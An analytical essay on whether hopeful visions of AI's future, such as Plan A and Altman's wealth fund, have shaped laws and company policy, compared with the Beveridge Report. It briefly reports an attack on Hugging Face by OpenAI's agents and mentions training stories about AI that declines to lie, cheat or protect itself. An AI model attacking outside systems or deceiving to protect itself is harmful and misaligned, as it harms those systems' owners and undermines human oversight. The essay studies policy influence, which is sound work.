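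For a second collection, Silverbook produced half a billion tokens of stories about perfectly kind, angelic beings. The plan was to tell a model that it was one of these beings, so that it would avoid its associations with fictional AI. Silverbook's *Special Persona Training* reports "mildly positive results" from a first test by Geodesic, the research group behind the study by Tice and colleagues. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on this kind of research.

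One might object that these documents teach a model falsehoods by describing AI systems as more trustworthy than they are. A commenter quoted alongside the grant announcement replies that if the method works, the descriptions become accurate, because training has produced the kind of AI they describe.

Nearly all the successful documents describe how an AI system behaves when it could lie, cheat or protect itself, and they contain very little about how a society with advanced AI would share its wealth or choose its leaders. Nobody seems to have tested whether text about viatopia or a national wealth fund changes a model's behavior. So far, the evidence supports writing about trustworthy AI characters, which a novelist could do without describing a good future.

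## Whether the visions have shaped laws, agreements or company policy

A vision can influence policy without persuading the general public, because it may need to reach only a few officials or company directors. Such influence is hard to show. A general resemblance isn't enough, because similar ideas often occur to different people. A law that paid citizens a share of AI profits, for example, might have been inspired by Altman's essay, by Alaska's oil dividend or by neither. Good evidence would be an official document that cites the vision, a participant in the decision who credits it, or a shared feature so distinctive that coincidence is unlikely.

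### What influence looked like in the 1940s

Britain's Beveridge Report easily meets this standard. In December 1942, during the Second World War, the economist William Beveridge published a plan for social insurance. Workers would pay a flat weekly contribution, and everyone would receive the same basic benefits in sickness, unemployment and old age. He called want, disease, ignorance, squalor and idleness five giants that Britain had to overcome, which gave the public a goal to remember. He also worked out what people would pay and receive. The report sold hundreds of thousands of copies.

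Historians can trace Beveridge's plan into law. In February 1943 about 120 MPs voted against the wartime coalition because it wouldn't commit itself to the plan. A later government white paper accepted most of Beveridge's proposals and discussed them by name. In 1946 James Griffiths, who had moved the MPs' amendment, took the national insurance bill through Parliament as minister. Even the government's changes show that politicians were working from Beveridge's plan. He wanted an average of eight shillings a week for every child after the first, and the government paid five.

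William Beveridge had advantages that few writers on AI have. Ministers had asked him to review the existing schemes, Britain had run compulsory insurance since 1911, and officials already knew how to collect the contributions.

### The contest and the national fund

When the Future of Life Institute launched its worldbuilding contest in 2022, it claimed that several of its policy initiatives had begun at its 2019 summit. This is a participant's own account, and the institute didn't name the initiatives or say whether any government had adopted one.

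No one seems to have made a similar claim about the 2022 contest. To reach an audience, the institute considered working with screenwriters or placing the winning stories in major media, and it later made a podcast series about the winners. If an entry had shaped policy, a grant or a bill might mention it. If a city adopted liquid democracy, that wouldn't show that Wagner's entry had influenced it, because people were discussing the idea long before he included it.

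The influence of Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share in the economy is easier to trace, but mostly within his own company. In April 2026, five years after his essay, OpenAI proposed in a paper that the government create a Public Wealth Fund. The paper doesn't oblige OpenAI to pay into the fund.

Congress came closest to Altman's idea of giving citizens shares in July 2025, when it created savings accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market. But the investor Brad Gerstner led the campaign for the accounts, and the law lacks the unusual features of Altman's plan, such as annual payments to adults and a tax that large companies would pay in their own shares.

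Governments may not have planned enough to choose between such schemes. Two months after OpenAI's paper, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

### Who read *AI 2027* and Plan A

The best-known government reader of any of these scenarios is JD Vance, the American vice president. Axios' *First look* reports that he read *AI 2027*, and tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that he said it worried him. When an interviewer asked in 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

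People drew opposite conclusions from this answer. Some thought *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance still saw AI as an arms race. Others replied that Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president hadn't dismissed a pause. The interview shows that the scenario reached the top of the government and affected what one reader worried about, but not that it changed policy. *AI 2027* was also a warning, so this is evidence about the influence of warnings more than of hopeful visions.

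No senior official seems to have said publicly that Plan A changed their mind. The AI Futures Project says it drew on discussions with policymakers, national security experts and people at AI companies while writing the scenario, so if a feature of Plan A later appeared in a bill, the idea might have come from an official in the first place.

Some company staff have praised the plan. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak didn't agree with everything in it but loved its push for transparency and for spreading AI widely. To meet the plan's call for transparency, OpenAI would have to publish how it trains its models, and Barak's approval doesn't commit the company to doing so.

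Kokotajlo himself told a Senate subcommittee that automating AI research was "a recipe for disaster". In his five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he asked for much more openness from AI companies and for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He argued that cutting this to 10%, for example, would slow the race and leave more for safety work and cheaper services. The statement doesn't mention Plan A, an agreement with China or a good future.

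Both requests fit Plan A, so writing the scenario may have helped its authors decide what to ask for. It may also have made them prominent enough for senators to invite. But they gave the senators a warning followed by the two practical requests, and left out the hopeful part of the scenario.

That may reflect how Kokotajlo sees his job. The reporter who wrote Semafor's *View* thought Plan A read a bit like a fairy tale, because world leaders set aside politics and greed, but he wondered whether its optimism could persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He hoped that "more savvy people" would use it to write something more inspiring.

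### Why Kokotajlo raised the odds

In early August 2026, Kokotajlo discussed Plan A's chances on a Lawfare podcast. The host, Kevin Frazier, noted that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt it from 15% to 18%. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which AI companies race as fast as they can, from 30% to 20%. Frazier linked the changes to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

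Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a letter in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter.

The summer's events led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate for Plan D, doing nothing, by ten percentage points and to raise his estimate for Plan A, his own recommendation, by only three. If his estimates cover every outcome, the other seven points went to other outcomes, perhaps a short slowdown by the United States alone or an attempt to hold China back. An attack and pressure from employees explain the revision, and he didn't mention any official whom Plan A had persuaded.

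The employees signed their letter after both the release of Plan A and the Hugging Face attack, so the timing alone doesn't show that the scenario prompted it. The attack alarmed people inside the industry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander writes that Roon, an OpenAI researcher, "seems spooked".

Proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also resemble one of the visions without crediting it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other, which Plan A also needs. If automated AI research becomes too dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work, much as Kokotajlo suggested to the Senate. But they present their proposals as a response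 to the employees' letter. They also want to extend America's lead over China, whereas Plan A would let other countries catch up.

### What the agreements and laws aim for

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These provisions could help prevent accidents or misconduct, but they don't settle who should benefit from superintelligence or what people would live on if they lost their jobs to it.

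Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, along with talks that it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Plan A also begins with an agreement between these two countries. But the reported terms don't include features that would suggest Plan A influenced them, such as foreign inspectors in chip factories or a shared limit on AI's abilities. According to Reuters, China used a different name for the talks, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

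According to Semafor, China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation. This aim is broader than preventing harm, but it leaves open what the countries would cooperate to achieve.

California has gone a little further. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. CalCompute would be an actual institution with a positive purpose, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

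Another California bill, SB 813, is better evidence that a proposed design can reach a legislature. Its 2025 text would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This closely resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which the government sets goals and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The arrangement is unusual enough that the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Clark and Hadfield proposed a way to regulate AI and did not describe the kind of society it should lead to.

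In Congress, the measures closest to passing also concern dangers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that after the Democrats' large gains in November 2026, an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding Trump's veto would be much harder, requiring 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The ideas he thinks could win bipartisan support include preventing China from stealing AI models, controlling chip exports, protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and installing "kill switches".

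Plan A also has kill switches, but they let a rival country destroy data centres if the agreement collapses. A law requiring a company to be able to turn off its own model would be a very different measure, despite the shared name.

### Plans for a crisis, or institutions built from incidents

The economist Milton Friedman argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project released Plan A with this argument in mind. tportal reports that Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes that Plan A will be part of the public debate by then.

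No government adopted Plan A in its first five months, but if Friedman was right, that proves little. The Beveridge Report had far more public support, and Parliament still took two and a half years to pass the first act based on it. Alexander also suggests that Plan A can be useful without being adopted. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or wants to gut safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the policy leads and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A.

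The opposing view is that institutions grow out of accidents and bargaining, and that people add a vision afterwards to explain what they have built. Luisa Rodriguez put part of this argument to Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours. She said that arms control agreements were built piecemeal over about 40 years, in response to particular crises and without an overall plan.

He agreed that people will probably muddle through with AI if they succeed at all, but thought their chances of success depend on how well they prepare. Armies plan every offensive even though no war goes to plan. He also expects Plan A to look less like a single treaty and more like the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly despite recent hostility and continued spying. This is a good defence of planning, but it implies that the finished institutions might look quite different from the plan.

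The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of both views. Plan A had offered a detailed proposal only days earlier, yet companies and politicians mostly discussed smaller measures. Altman spoke to reporters while visiting Congress in August. According to notes that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman called the employees' letter very important and said OpenAI had taken part in its "language". He was open to mandatory testing of models before release, but added that the "right version matters a lot". He also thought independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. Helping to word a demand and then negotiating over the rules fits the bargaining view well.

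Friedman's argument is hard to disprove, because someone who agrees with him could say that the attack wasn't a big enough crisis. That may be true, but a bigger crisis could always come later. A fairer way to test the argument would be to decide in advance what counts as a crisis and which parts of the plan he would expect governments to adopt after one. For Plan A, a law requiring companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models would be strong evidence for his argument, since few governments would otherwise demand it.

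The Beveridge Report supports both views. The war made voters and politicians more willing to accept a large change, and the report gave them one to demand. But trade unions had complained about the patchwork of insurance schemes before ministers commissioned the review, and much of the new system came from the old one.

Kokotajlo has moved somewhat towards the second view. In Plan A, little important happens until the United States reaches an agreement with China. He told Lawfare that he may regret this, because domestic regulation might be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely. The ideas listed by 80,000 Hours include requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

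In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States. In November it added two more posts, one on verified disclosure of how companies divide their computing power and another on slowing AI by changing that division. A congressional committee could take up either idea without accepting the rest of Plan A. If a bill used the group's terms or percentages, the group's influence would be fairly easy to trace.
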